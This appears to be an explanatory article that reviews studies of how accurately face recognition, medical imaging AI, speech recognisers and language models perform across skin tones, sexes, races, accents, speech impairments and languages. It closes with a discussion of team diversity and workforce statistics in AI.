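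The database can also make a disparity look smaller than it is. In another example from NIST's guide, West African women had 19 times as many false alarms as East European women, but the database held only 10,675 West African women, so the ratio per comparison was about 50. The same algorithm would have a higher false alarm rate for West African women if a police force used it with a database that included many more of them.

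## How large are the gaps in medical AI?

NIST can run hundreds of face recognition algorithms on the same photos. Medical AI has no common test on that scale, so the evidence comes from separate studies of different diseases. Many of these studies report a gap between groups without testing what caused it.

Many of these studies use AUC, which measures how well a program ranks sick patients above healthy ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Unlike sensitivity, AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. A program may miss more disease in one group because it is bad at telling sick people from healthy ones in that group, which lowers the group's AUC. It may also miss more because it gives everyone in the group lower scores, which doesn't affect the group's AUC.

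### Skin cancer on light and dark skin

Before 2022, no public test collection included biopsy-confirmed images of cancer on dark skin. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues built one from the records of Stanford's clinics and described it in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022). Their Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) collection has 656 photos of biopsied lesions. Of these, 207 show dark skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI), including 48 of cancer, and 208 show light skin (types I and II), including 49 of cancer. The researchers matched the two groups as closely as they could by diagnosis, age, sex and date.

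They tested three programs that classify lesions as benign or malignant. They then fine-tuned two of the programs on 60% of the DDI images and tested them on images they had held back, repeating this with 20 random splits. The table shows the AUCs.

| Program | Developers' original test | DDI, light skin | DDI, dark skin | Light skin, after fine-tuning | Dark skin, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
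| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | Not tested | Not tested |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

All three programs did worse on dark skin than on light skin, and DeepDerm did no better than chance on dark skin. But all three also did far worse on light skin than in their original tests, and that drop was larger than the gap between skin tones. DDI is a hard test because it contains only lesions that looked suspicious enough for a doctor to biopsy.

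The gaps in sensitivity were even larger. DeepDerm detected 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin, so it missed about 15 of 49 on light skin and 37 of 48 on dark skin. ModelDerm detected 41% and 12%. Both programs raised fewer false alarms on dark skin. DeepDerm correctly classified 68% of the benign lesions on dark skin as benign, compared with 38% on light skin. Some of the gap in sensitivity therefore arose because the programs tended to classify lesions on dark skin as benign, whether or not they were.

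Fine-tuning on DDI closed the gap in AUC and improved results for both groups, which is good evidence that the programs had lacked relevant training data. It doesn't show which data they had lacked, because DDI added examples of uncommon cancers as well as of dark skin. Of the 48 cancers on dark skin, 32 were uncommon types, compared with 7 of the 49 on light skin.

When Daneshjou and colleagues left out the uncommon diseases, ModelDerm's gap disappeared (AUC 0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark). The other two programs still did worse on dark skin, by 0.09 and 0.13, but these figures are very uncertain because only 16 cancers on dark skin remained in the test. The gap also disappeared for three dermatologists who judged the same photos. Their combined AUC was 0.75 on light skin and 0.62 on dark skin for all diseases, but 0.80 and 0.81 for common diseases.

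The researchers also retrained DeepDerm with three methods designed to make a model work equally well across groups, but none reduced the gap. They took this as a further sign that the training data was at fault. However, they had applied the methods to equalise results across image sources, which are only loosely related to skin tone.

Later work has mostly confirmed the gap without settling its cause. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) reproduced both the gap and the effect of fine-tuning. It also found that programs did better when a lesion contrasted strongly with the skin around it, and that fine-tuning on varied images narrowed the difference between high- and low-contrast lesions too. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (December 2025), which combined 18 studies, found that accuracy tended to be higher on lighter skin and was substantially lower in community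 clinics and on smartphone photos. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026) quotes combined AUCs for dermatology of 0.89 for skin types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI, a gap of 0.07, which is smaller than any of the three in the DDI study.

Newer models that can discuss images may do worse. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) compared several on 3,333 photos of ten common kinds of skin disease. Two medical models, MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med, did worst on type VI skin, scoring 28.1% and 9.8%. The developers of a competing model ran this comparison, and the photos came from an online collection whose labels Daneshjou and colleagues consider unreliable.

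### Skin tone or unfamiliar diseases?

Public collections of skin images consist mainly of cancers and lesions that resemble them, but many patients go to a clinic with eczema or an infection. If a program fails on a dark-skinned patient with eczema, its training data may have included too few images of dark skin, too few of eczema, or both.

Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tried to separate these causes. They took a program trained on 41,290 cases and tested it on 2,250 new ones from clinics around San Francisco. They counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the program's top three. Accuracy was 82.6% on cases from the same sources as the training data, but 73.6% on the new cases photographed by clinicians and 70.7% on those photographed by patients.

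Infections were more common in the new cases than in the training data. When the researchers resampled the new cases to match the mix of conditions in the training data, accuracy rose to 83.6% and 79.1%. Skin type, age and sex were not significantly associated with the program's errors.

This is strong evidence that the mix of diseases caused much of the drop, but weak evidence that skin tone didn't matter, because only 63 of the cases had a recorded skin type of V or VI. If accuracy in that group was about 73%, chance alone could move the measured figure by 11 points either way. Google paid for the study, and its employees helped design it.

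The same study shows how much the choice of additional data can matter. Retraining the program with a random fifth of the new cases raised its accuracy on clinicians' photos from 72.6% to 74.2%. When the researchers instead favoured cases of conditions that were rare in the original training data, accuracy reached 83.7%.

*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using public data. A model trained on skin cancer images had a balanced accuracy of 0.62 when it sorted lesions into eight familiar types. This fell to 0.21 when it sorted mostly unfamiliar conditions into seven broad categories, not much better than the 0.14 expected from guessing. On the DDI images, the gap between the best and worst skin-tone groups ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 across four models. The cancer model did worst on the lightest skin, and a general-purpose model did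 worst on the darkest.

The researchers conclude that unfamiliar diseases matter more than skin tone. But their comparison is rough, because the DDI test had only two possible answers, so guessing would score 0.5. The test also included only 55 to 77 images per skin-tone group, so chance alone could produce some gap between the best and worst groups.

Trials with patients haven't resolved the question, because they have included so few people with dark skin. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes PROVE-AI, a study of 435 people in which a program detected 96.8% of melanomas. White people made up 96% of the participants, which leaves about 17 others, too few for a useful estimate of how well the program works on dark skin.

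### Chest X-rays

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network on two public collections of chest X-rays, varying the ratio of men to women (*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, 2020). The networks consistently did worse on whichever sex was scarce in the training data. Because the researchers controlled the ratio, the experiment showed that a shortage of one sex can cause a gap in performance.

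Later experiments suggest that imbalance has little effect unless it is extreme. As described earlier, removing every woman from one set of chest X-rays widened the gap in false negative rates from 1 percentage point to 6. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, changing the share of women had almost no effect on accuracy. Its main experiments fine-tuned models already trained on both sexes, which may explain this result.

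The most widely discussed gap is in underdiagnosis, where a program reports that a sick patient is healthy, which may delay treatment. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examined this in three large chest X-ray datasets and a fourth that combined several sources. The models consistently missed disease more often in groups that health systems have served poorly, including women and Black patients. But the researchers didn't change who was in the datasets, so the study doesn't show that under-representation caused these gaps.

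Alluhaibi quotes later figures from Kurian and colleagues for two of the most widely used collections, CheXpert from Stanford and MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital. The table shows the difference in sensitivity between groups, in percentage points.

| Groups compared by | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| Age | 27.2 | 24.5 |
| Race | 22.6 | 28.1 |

In another study that Alluhaibi cites, by Jackson, Yan and Malin, the racial gap in false negative rates started at only about 8.4 points. There is no single figure for the racial gap in chest X-ray AI because the studies covered different diseases, used different thresholds and compared different groups. Alluhaibi declined to combine their results for this reason.

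Vision-language models, which learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports, have similar gaps. In 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested one on the MIMIC-CXR dataset. The model's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points. Both groups were large, with 29,209 entries for the older women and 25,350 for the younger ones.

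A difference in prevalence, or how common a disease is in each group, could explain a gap like this. Suppose a model learns that old people are more often ill and gives them higher scores. With one threshold for everyone, it will detect more of the sick old people but also wrongly flag more of the healthy ones. Among the young, it will miss more sick people and wrongly flag fewer healthy ones. In the 2025 study, which found this pattern, groups with more underdiagnosis tended to have less overdiagnosis. More X-rays of young women wouldn't necessarily help, because most of those X-rays would also come from healthy women.

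*Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* tested how prevalence affects models that read another kind of scan, which uses light and sound to detect artery disease. The researchers trained models on data in which the disease was equally common in both sexes, two or five times as common in men, or found only in men. They concluded that the models could use signs of a patient's sex as a shortcut to a diagnosis. The test included only 40 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Chest X-rays could allow the same shortcut. Mirugwe cites a 2024 finding from MIT that popular X-ray models can predict a patient's race, sex and age from the image.

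Faulty labels are another possible cause. Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, explain that software produced the labels for CheXpert and another large collection, ChestX-ray14, by searching radiologists' reports for the names of diseases. The labels in ChestX-ray14 contain enough errors to impair models trained on them. Faulty labels can also hide a gap. If radiologists overlooked a disease more often in Black patients, the labels would wrongly describe those patients as healthy, and a model that made the same mistake would be scored as correct.

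Jackson, Yan and Malin provide the best evidence that the make-up of the training data contributes to the racial gap. They corrected for differences in prevalence by oversampling, which shows a model some of the scarcer examples more than once. This reduced the racial gap in false negative rates by 74.7%, from about 8.4 percentage points to 2.1, with no material change in AUC. Adding artificial images reduced the gap by only 10.6%. Oversampling repeats images already in the dataset, so most of the gap closed without data from new patients.

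Medical AI can work better for women than for men, although medical research has long relied mainly on male patients. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection* reports one example, a program that detects the disease from brain scans.

### What a review of US studies found

*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* (Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues, August 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI in US medical imaging and related fields. Several of the studies found lower sensitivity, more underdiagnosis or other disadvantages for minority patients, particularly Black and Hispanic patients. The size and direction of the gaps varied, and the studies were too different to combine into one estimate.

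This conclusion rests on less evidence than 27 studies would normally provide. Judging by the review's descriptions, only about six of them measured how well an AI system worked for different racial or under-served groups. Two of those six tested systems that predicted deaths rather than interpreting images. Five others were about access to care. One of these covered children's waiting times in emergency departments, although the review's rules exclude studies that cover only children. The study by Larrazabal and colleagues is also among the 27, but it compared men and women.

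At least one study, of a program that helps doctors interpret breast ultrasound scans, reported no racial gap. Its title describes the result as "racial and ethnic non-bias".

Ojukwu and colleagues say that several studies attribute the disparities partly to a shortage of minority patients in the data. The studies usually inferred this explanation without testing it. Alluhaibi found the same emphasis in a wider set of 87 publications, where problems with data representation made up 38% of all the sources of bias mentioned. The review cautions that this figure measures how often researchers name a cause, not how much of the disparity it explains.

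### Using a system far from where it was built

Most studies so far tested programs on stored images. Chen and colleagues instead collected 171 studies, covering 209,772 patients, of systems that hospitals and clinics had approved or put into use. They compared the AI's accuracy with clinicians' accuracy on the same cases.

| Patients | AI accuracy | Clinicians' accuracy | Statistically significant difference? |
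|---|---|---|---|
| In the country or city where the AI was developed | 82.9% | 77.3% | Yes |
| Elsewhere | 74.1% | 76.3% | No |
| White and Asian | 82.0% | 78.1% | Yes |
| Black and multiracial | 79.7% | 79.2% | No |
| In high- and upper-middle-income countries | 81.6% | 77.5% | Yes |
| In lower-middle-income countries | 76.7% | 82.2% | No |

The AI systems beat clinicians near where they were built but not elsewhere. Their accuracy was 8.8 points lower in the studies done elsewhere, while the clinicians' accuracy was only one point lower. This suggests that the cases there weren't much harder. The comparison is indirect, however, because the studies spanned 24 years and tested different systems on different diseases.

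An AI system that merely equals clinicians could still be valuable where specialists are scarce, as Chen and colleagues argue, but their results don't establish that the systems were equal. Only eight of the studies came from lower-middle-income countries, and in those the AI was 5.5 points less accurate than clinicians. With so few studies, that difference could be real or due to chance. Chen and colleagues also warn that clinicians in poorly funded hospitals may be overworked, so matching them may not be good enough.

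The differences by race are harder to interpret. The AI systems were 2.3 points less accurate for Black and multiracial patients than for White and Asian patients, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers sometimes inferred patients' race from their country.

None of these comparisons shows that missing data caused the lower accuracy. When a system is used in another country, the patients are different, but so are the equipment, diseases and medical routines. Mirugwe describes a program that screens photos of the back of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. Its sensitivity was 87% in validation but 60% to 80% in public health settings in northern India. Its specificity there was as low as 14%, which means it would wrongly flag 86 of every 100 people without such damage.

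Part of the reason was that routine screening in India used cameras that don't require eye drops to widen the pupil, and their images were poorer than those used for validation. Adding Indian patients to the training data might help if their photos came from the same cameras, but with photos from a well-equipped research hospital, the data would still include few images like those the program has to read.

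How a hospital works can matter as much as its equipment. Mirugwe also describes a program made by the US company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients. The figure fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The program had partly relied on signs that doctors were already worried. It would probably do worse in a hospital where doctors order tests later, even if its patients were just like those in the training data.

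## How large are the gaps in speech recognition and language models?

Speech recognisers are easier to score than diagnostic programs, because a person who listens to the recording can usually write down the right answer. The standard measure is the word error rate (WER). Researchers compare the program's transcript with a human one and count the substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). They then divide the total by N, the number of words in the human transcript:

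WER = (S + D + I)/N

Suppose someone says "how do you spell exercise", which is five words.

| Program's transcript | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|
| how do you feel exercise | One substitution | 20% |
| how to spell exercise | One substitution, one deletion | 40% |
| how do you spell the exercise | One insertion | 20% |

The first two transcripts are real examples from *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025). The second has twice the error rate of the first but keeps the meaning, scoring 90% on a separate measure of meaning, compared with 42% for the first. WER can also exceed 100% because a program can insert any number of words that nobody said.

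### Black and white speakers in the United States

The best-known figures come from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), which tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The clips were matched by length and by the speaker's age and sex. The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. It was 41% for Black men, 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women. The WER was above 50%, a level at which a transcript may be too inaccurate to use, for 23% of the clips of Black speakers and 1.6% of those of white speakers.

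Unfamiliar words couldn't explain the gap. The vocabulary of Google's system, for example, included at least 98.7% of the words Black speakers used and 98.6% of those white speakers used. Koenecke and colleagues also found 206 pairs of short phrases in which a Black speaker and a white speaker had said exactly the same words. The error rate was still about twice as high for Black speakers, which points to pronunciation and rhythm. They thought the likely reason was too little training audio from Black speakers, but they couldn't examine the companies' training data.

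The matched phrases include only wording that both groups used, so they can't show how much grammar matters. In African American English, speakers can leave out "is" or "are", as in "he a pastor". *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) compared the effect of this with that of dropping a final consonant, as in "tes'" for "test", on five systems, using 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. The missing verb raised the WER of the whole utterance more than the dropped consonant did. The dropped consonant mainly affected the word it was in, and its effect on overall WER was statistically significant in only one system. Larger or better-trained versions of the systems made fewer errors overall but didn't consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

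Newer systems are much more accurate. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine freely available models on recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. All nine had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group. The table compares two of these models, OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, with the 2020 results.

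| Test | Black speakers | White speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, interviews, average of five systems | 35% | 19% | 16 points | 1.8 |
| 2020, identical phrases, average of five systems | 19% | 10% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 2026, Whisper large-v3 | 10.3% | 9.4% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |
| 2026, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |

Whisper has a smaller gap in error rates between Black and white speakers than Qwen, but Qwen makes fewer errors for both groups. Whisper's gap is small because it also did badly on white speakers. Its accuracy still varied by ethnic group, with an error rate of only about 3.3% for the best-served group. For Qwen, the most accurate of the nine models overall, the difference between Black and white speakers' error rates is smaller than in 2020, but the ratio is larger. The comparison with 2020 is rough because speakers in the newer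 test read set sentences instead of using their own grammar, so the test probably misses errors caused by features such as a missing verb.

### Accents

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings to see whether newer systems have smaller accent gaps. In each set, they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average word error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points across the sets, and it narrowed significantly over time in only two. In one of those two, the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points.

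Some new systems were far worse than older ones. When Meta released a model designed for more than a thousand languages, its WER for one minority accent was 65 points higher than that of the previous system in the study. Users can keep using an older model, so the study is stronger evidence that new releases don't reliably help than that the best available system has stopped improving. The study also suggests that developers may not notice these failures because many standard tests don't explicitly cover a range of accents. Developers' technical reports for these systems contained 61 evaluations on standard tests, and only 12 of those tests explicitly covered such a range.

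A larger model can be worse at recognizing some accents than a smaller one from the same family. Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper medium had a WER of 13.2% on Indian-accented English, while Whisper large-v3 had 19.0%. About half of the larger model's errors were inserted words, many of them in phrases it kept repeating. It also output phrases that weren't spoken, such as "go and see what happens" in place of "grow sea monkeys". Qwen3-ASR-1.7B did much better, with error rates between 4.4% and 8.0% across six accents.

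In *CARB* (November 2026), Al-Ali, Marew and colleagues published recordings of 138 people from 54 countries reading the same short answers in English. Three English tutors judged how strong each person's accent was. The average word error rate across eight recognisers was roughly twice as high for people with heavy accents as for native speakers. For two of the speakers, the tutors also judged whether each answer was pronounced acceptably. The best recogniser still made a mistake in about 40% of the acceptably pronounced answers, and the worst in 71% to 80%.

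Al-Ali and colleagues attribute those mistakes purely to accent, but their evidence doesn't establish that. More than half of the test answers were single words, which are hard to recognise in any accent without context, and two speakers can't represent everyone with an accent. The doubling of the word error rate is more convincing because everyone read the same answers.

Other recent figures are harder to interpret because the recordings differ in more than accent. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports a WER of about 38% for the strongest models it tested, compared with 2% to 3% for the same models on a standard set of audiobook recordings. Some of that difference could come from the microphones or the material. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial and open systems on conversations from YouTube. The lowest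 WER from any system was 7% for Indian English and 24% for Scottish English. Most Scots speak English as their first language, so high error rates for an accent need not reflect how well the speaker knows English.

### Stuttering and impaired speech

Dysarthria is difficulty controlling the muscles used in speech, often caused by cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, a stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Many people with it also have trouble using a keyboard, so they could gain more than most from speech recognition. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services in September 2025.

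| Severity | Speakers | WER, best service | WER, worst service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% | 31.6% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% | 68.8% |

The best services had almost closed the gap for the two people with mild dysarthria, but every service got more than half the words wrong for the four with severe dysarthria. Eight speakers are too few for precise estimates, and two of the people with severe dysarthria had average WERs 28 points apart. OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes switched to another language when transcribing severely impaired speech, and prompting it to transcribe English word for word lowered its WER from 60.1% to 52.9%.

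Training on impaired speech helps considerably. Zheng and colleagues organised a competition and gave developers training recordings of people with five conditions that affect speech. The winning system had a word error rate of 8.1% on new speakers, compared with 17.8% for a version of Whisper without this training. The winners also started from a different model and changed how they divided up the audio, so the new data may not account for the whole improvement.

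Recognition didn't improve the most for the group with the most data. People with Parkinson's disease supplied 73% of the training audio, and their WER fell from 17.1% with Whisper without this training to an average of 10.1% with the top five systems. For people with ALS, it fell from 16.9% to 7.4%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the speakers with ALS may have varied less, which would make their speech easier to learn from.

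*Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (November 2026) reports further progress. Fine-tuning an NVIDIA model cut its error rate from 20.4% to 8.5% for people with cerebral palsy and from 7.5% to 4.8% for people with Parkinson's disease. The gap between the two groups fell from about 13 percentage points to 4. Each group had only 9 to 11 speakers, so these figures have wide margins of error.

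Researchers testing speech recognition on people who stutter have to decide what counts as a correct transcript. Someone dictating an email wants the words they meant to say, but a speech therapist may need every repeated sound. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, scored 11 models on stuttered speech both ways. The best model for intended words had a word error rate (WER) of 13.9% on that measure, but 22.0% when the correct transcript included the repetitions. The best model for exact transcripts had a WER of 17.2% on those, but 27.4% for intended words. A company that relies on a single score could choose the wrong product. The test didn't include fluent speakers answering the same questions, so it doesn't measure how much worse the models do for people who stutter.

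### The same systems in different languages

FLEURS is a widely used speech test in which people read translations of the same sentences in about a hundred languages. Tu and colleagues compared results on FLEURS with results on their YouTube conversations. The table gives the lowest WER any system achieved.

| Language | Reading translated sentences | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 2.7% | 9.6% |
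| Indonesian | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Malay | 3.9% | 25.2% |
| Filipino | 6.6% | 23.7% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 7.8% | 37.1% |

Egyptian Arabic is about 5 points behind Vietnamese on translated sentences and 27 points behind in conversation. Noisier videos could explain part of the increase, but translated sentences read aloud carefully clearly miss much of what makes ordinary speech difficult.

A single error rate for a language can also hide large differences between its varieties. The lowest WER for conversational Arabic was 14% in recordings from Syria and 51% in those from Morocco. For varieties of Chinese, Tu and colleagues counted wrong characters instead of wrong words, and the lowest error rates ranged from 6% for Cantonese to 43% for Gan.

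Word error rates aren't strictly comparable between languages, because languages divide meaning into words differently. The Turkish word "evlerimizde" means "in our houses". A recogniser that gets one ending wrong in the Turkish word has an error rate of 100%, while one that gets one of the three English words wrong has an error rate of 33%. Comparisons between varieties of one language, or between two systems in the same language, are safer.

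### Translated and culture-bound questions

Language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and chatbots use them to write answers. To compare a model's performance across languages, researchers often translate one set of questions and count the correct answers in each language. This keeps the subject matter the same, but problems with the translation can also lower a score.

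Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions in English and 80% of them in Swahili. If the translators garbled 50 of the Swahili questions, and the model could only guess among four options on those, it would get about 12 of them right instead of 45. Bad translation would account for about 3 points of the 10-point gap. Fluent speakers can check the questions for such errors, and a group of them can take the test to show what score is achievable.

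Some questions are also culture-bound, meaning they depend on knowledge particular to one place. A question about American property law still tests knowledge of American law when it is perfectly translated into Swahili. A model could do well on many such questions but be unable to explain how to register land in Tanzania, so the translated test would make the gap look too small. The test could also make the gap look too large, because the model would lose marks for not knowing in Swahili things that few Swahili speakers would ask about.

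Questions written locally avoid this problem, but the Tanzanian questions may be harder than the American ones. The best approach is to use both kinds and report the results separately. The translated questions, with the culture-bound ones removed, show whether the model performs worse when the language changes. The local questions show whether it is useful to the people who speak that language.

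### Tokenisation

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. Developers usually build the tokeniser from a large sample of text. The process starts with very small units and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs together, until it has a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens. If most of the sample is in English, common English words become single tokens, while words in languages that are rarer in the sample stay split into several.

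The way computers store text can make this worse. In the usual encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes up one byte, an Arabic letter two, and a Hindi or Thai character three. Many tokenisers start from bytes, so they have to merge more pieces to form a whole Hindi word. The greeting "namaste" is six characters, or 18 bytes, in Hindi script, so a tokeniser trained on no Hindi could split it into as many as 18 tokens.

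Companies generally charge developers by the token, and a model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once. This example uses a price of $2 per million tokens and a limit of 150,000 tokens.

| | English | A language split into three times as many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per page | 500 | 1,500 |
| Cost of processing 1,000 pages | $1 | $3 |
| Pages the model can handle at once | 300 | 100 |

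Answers also take about three times as long to appear, because the model writes one token at a time. If a developer trains a model on a billion tokens in each language, the model has only a third as much text to learn from in the second language.

Lower prices and higher limits reduce the harm without changing the ratio. If the price falls by 90%, the thousand pages cost 10 cents in English and 30 cents in the other language, a difference that few users would notice. To change the ratio, developers have to rebuild the tokeniser with more text from the scarcer languages, usually with a larger vocabulary so that English doesn't lose many of its tokens. They then have to train the model to use the new tokens.

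### Dialect, accent and the content of answers

A model can also respond differently to two people who use the same language. To test whether dialect causes the difference, researchers need pairs of messages that differ only in dialect. Koenecke and colleagues compared such pairs on a small scale using GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words that the model gives a reasonable chance of coming next at each step, so a high value means that the model predicted the wording poorly.

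| Standard English | Perplexity | Same phrase without the verb | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| He's a pastor | 67 | He a pastor | 305 |
| Where are they from? | 20 | Where they from? | 570 |
| We're able to fight for the cause | 51 | We able to fight for the cause | 54 |

The effect ranged from enormous to negligible, but the results come from a few chosen phrases and an old model. A phrase's low probability also doesn't show that the model misunderstands it. A newer model might assign "Where they from?" a low probability and still answer it correctly.

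Researchers could ask a model 1,000 questions, each in both standard English and dialect. If it answered 30 correctly only in standard English and 10 correctly only in dialect, it would give 20 fewer correct answers in dialect, a gap of 2 percentage points. The researchers should also ask the standard English version twice, because models can give different answers to identical questions. To test whether a model gives worse answers to people who seem less educated or foreign, they could ask the same question and change only a short description of the user.

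Lower accuracy is a different problem from prejudiced content. Suppose someone with a strong accent asks a voice assistant for advice on a career in nursing. If the assistant mistakes "nursing" for "nursery" and talks about childcare, that is a recognition error, and more training audio might prevent it. If it recognizes "nursing" correctly but recommends lower-paid jobs than it would to someone else, better recognition won't help, and could do harm by making the accent easier for the model to detect.

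Researchers can separate mishearing from prejudice by checking the transcripts before they judge the answers. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) did this with artificial voices in several accents. Two of its models, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni, transcribed every accent about equally well, with WERs between 5.8% and 9.1%, so mishearing would be unlikely to explain any difference in the quality of their answers. Error rates may be higher for real speakers, because artificial voices are clear and lack much of the variety in human speech. When the researchers asked the models to name the accents, 95% of the answers were "Mainstream US English", whatever the accent was. That doesn't rule out prejudice, since an accent could influence a model's answer even if the model can't name it.

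*VIBE* (2026) used recordings of real people to measure how much their accents biased models' responses in five kinds of open-ended task. Newer models weren't consistently less biased. On a shopping task, the bias score was 19.9 for Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio and 4.4 for its later Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. But on another task, the earlier model scored 6.2 and the later one 12.9.

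## Do more diverse teams build systems that work more equally?

Developers decide which tests to run on a speech recogniser, and Metzger and colleagues found that most of the tests in developers' reports didn't explicitly cover a range of accents. Developers would plausibly choose differently if more of them had accents that recognisers get wrong. People make the same argument about face recognition and medicine, saying that a team that includes more groups will build a system that works more equally for them.

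### From a colleague's warning to a changed product

The argument is that a team member from a group the system serves poorly foresees or notices a failure, the rest of the team takes the warning seriously, and someone with enough authority changes the product.

Suppose an engineer has a 60% chance of noticing a fault, and her team has a 50% chance of taking her warning seriously and then a 50% chance of fixing the fault before release. The chance of a fix is 15%. If the team hires a second engineer who is just as likely to notice the fault, independently of the first, the chance that at least one of them notices rises to 84%, but the chance of a fix rises only to 21%. If the team instead kept only the first engineer and always took her warnings seriously, the chance of a fix would be 30%.

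Most of the evidence for the first step is testimony. In *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (2026), de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes collected accounts from 25 people on four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. One project translated sign language, and another used face recognition to apply lipstick. One participant said having a deaf person on the project "completely changed the way we worked", and another said a deaf colleague had led the team to rethink how people would interact with the system. A third described revising a dataset to include people with vitiligo, which causes pale patches of skin. These accounts suggest that all three steps can happen.

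The interviews don't show how often the steps happen, because the researchers didn't measure the finished products or compare these teams with less diverse ones. No participant reported conflict caused by diversity, although other studies of software teams have found some. The interviews weren't anonymous, and de Souza Santos and colleagues warn that people may have given socially acceptable answers. Twenty of the 25 participants were white and one was Black, so the study has little first-hand testimony about race.

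A later paper, *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026), lists a homogeneous team among six warning signs of bias. It draws on the same four projects and the same round of interviews, so it isn't independent support.

Evidence on whether teams listen to under-represented members is indirect. *Decoding Gender Bias* (Craig and Van Effenterre, 2024) studied 60,000 mock video interviews on a website for software engineers. Interviewers rated women's code and problem solving 12% of a standard deviation lower than men's, which would put the average woman at about the 45th percentile of men. Automated measures of coding performance explained only half the gap. The rest could reflect prejudice, or differences in quality that those measures missed. If colleagues undervalue women's code, they may also undervalue women's warnings, but the study didn't test that.

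The third step has the weakest evidence. Neither study followed an employee's warning through to a measured change in a system's error rates.

### Who works in AI

In 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, published *Discriminating Systems*, a report on diversity in AI. According to the report, women were 18% of authors at leading AI conferences, 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google. Black workers made up 2.5% of the whole workforce at Google and 4% at both Facebook and Microsoft.

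The most recent figures on women come from LinkedIn's analysis of its members' profiles. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) reports the results for the United States, and Carrier Management (2026) reports those for 27 countries.

| Group of workers | Women's share |
|---|---|
| New hires in US jobs outside AI, 2025 | 50% |
| New hires in US AI jobs, 2025 | 26% |
| New US hires as "member of technical staff", 2025 | 18% |
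| US data annotators | About 50% |
| AI jobs at AI companies, 27 countries | 27% |
| AI jobs at other companies, 27 countries | 31% |
| Executives at AI companies, 27 countries | 13% |

The median advertised salary for a "member of technical staff", a common title for researchers and engineers at AI laboratories, is $223,000. For data annotators, who label examples for models to learn from, it is $51,000. LinkedIn counts a business as an AI company if at least a tenth of its jobs are explicitly AI-related, according to The Persistent, an online publication.

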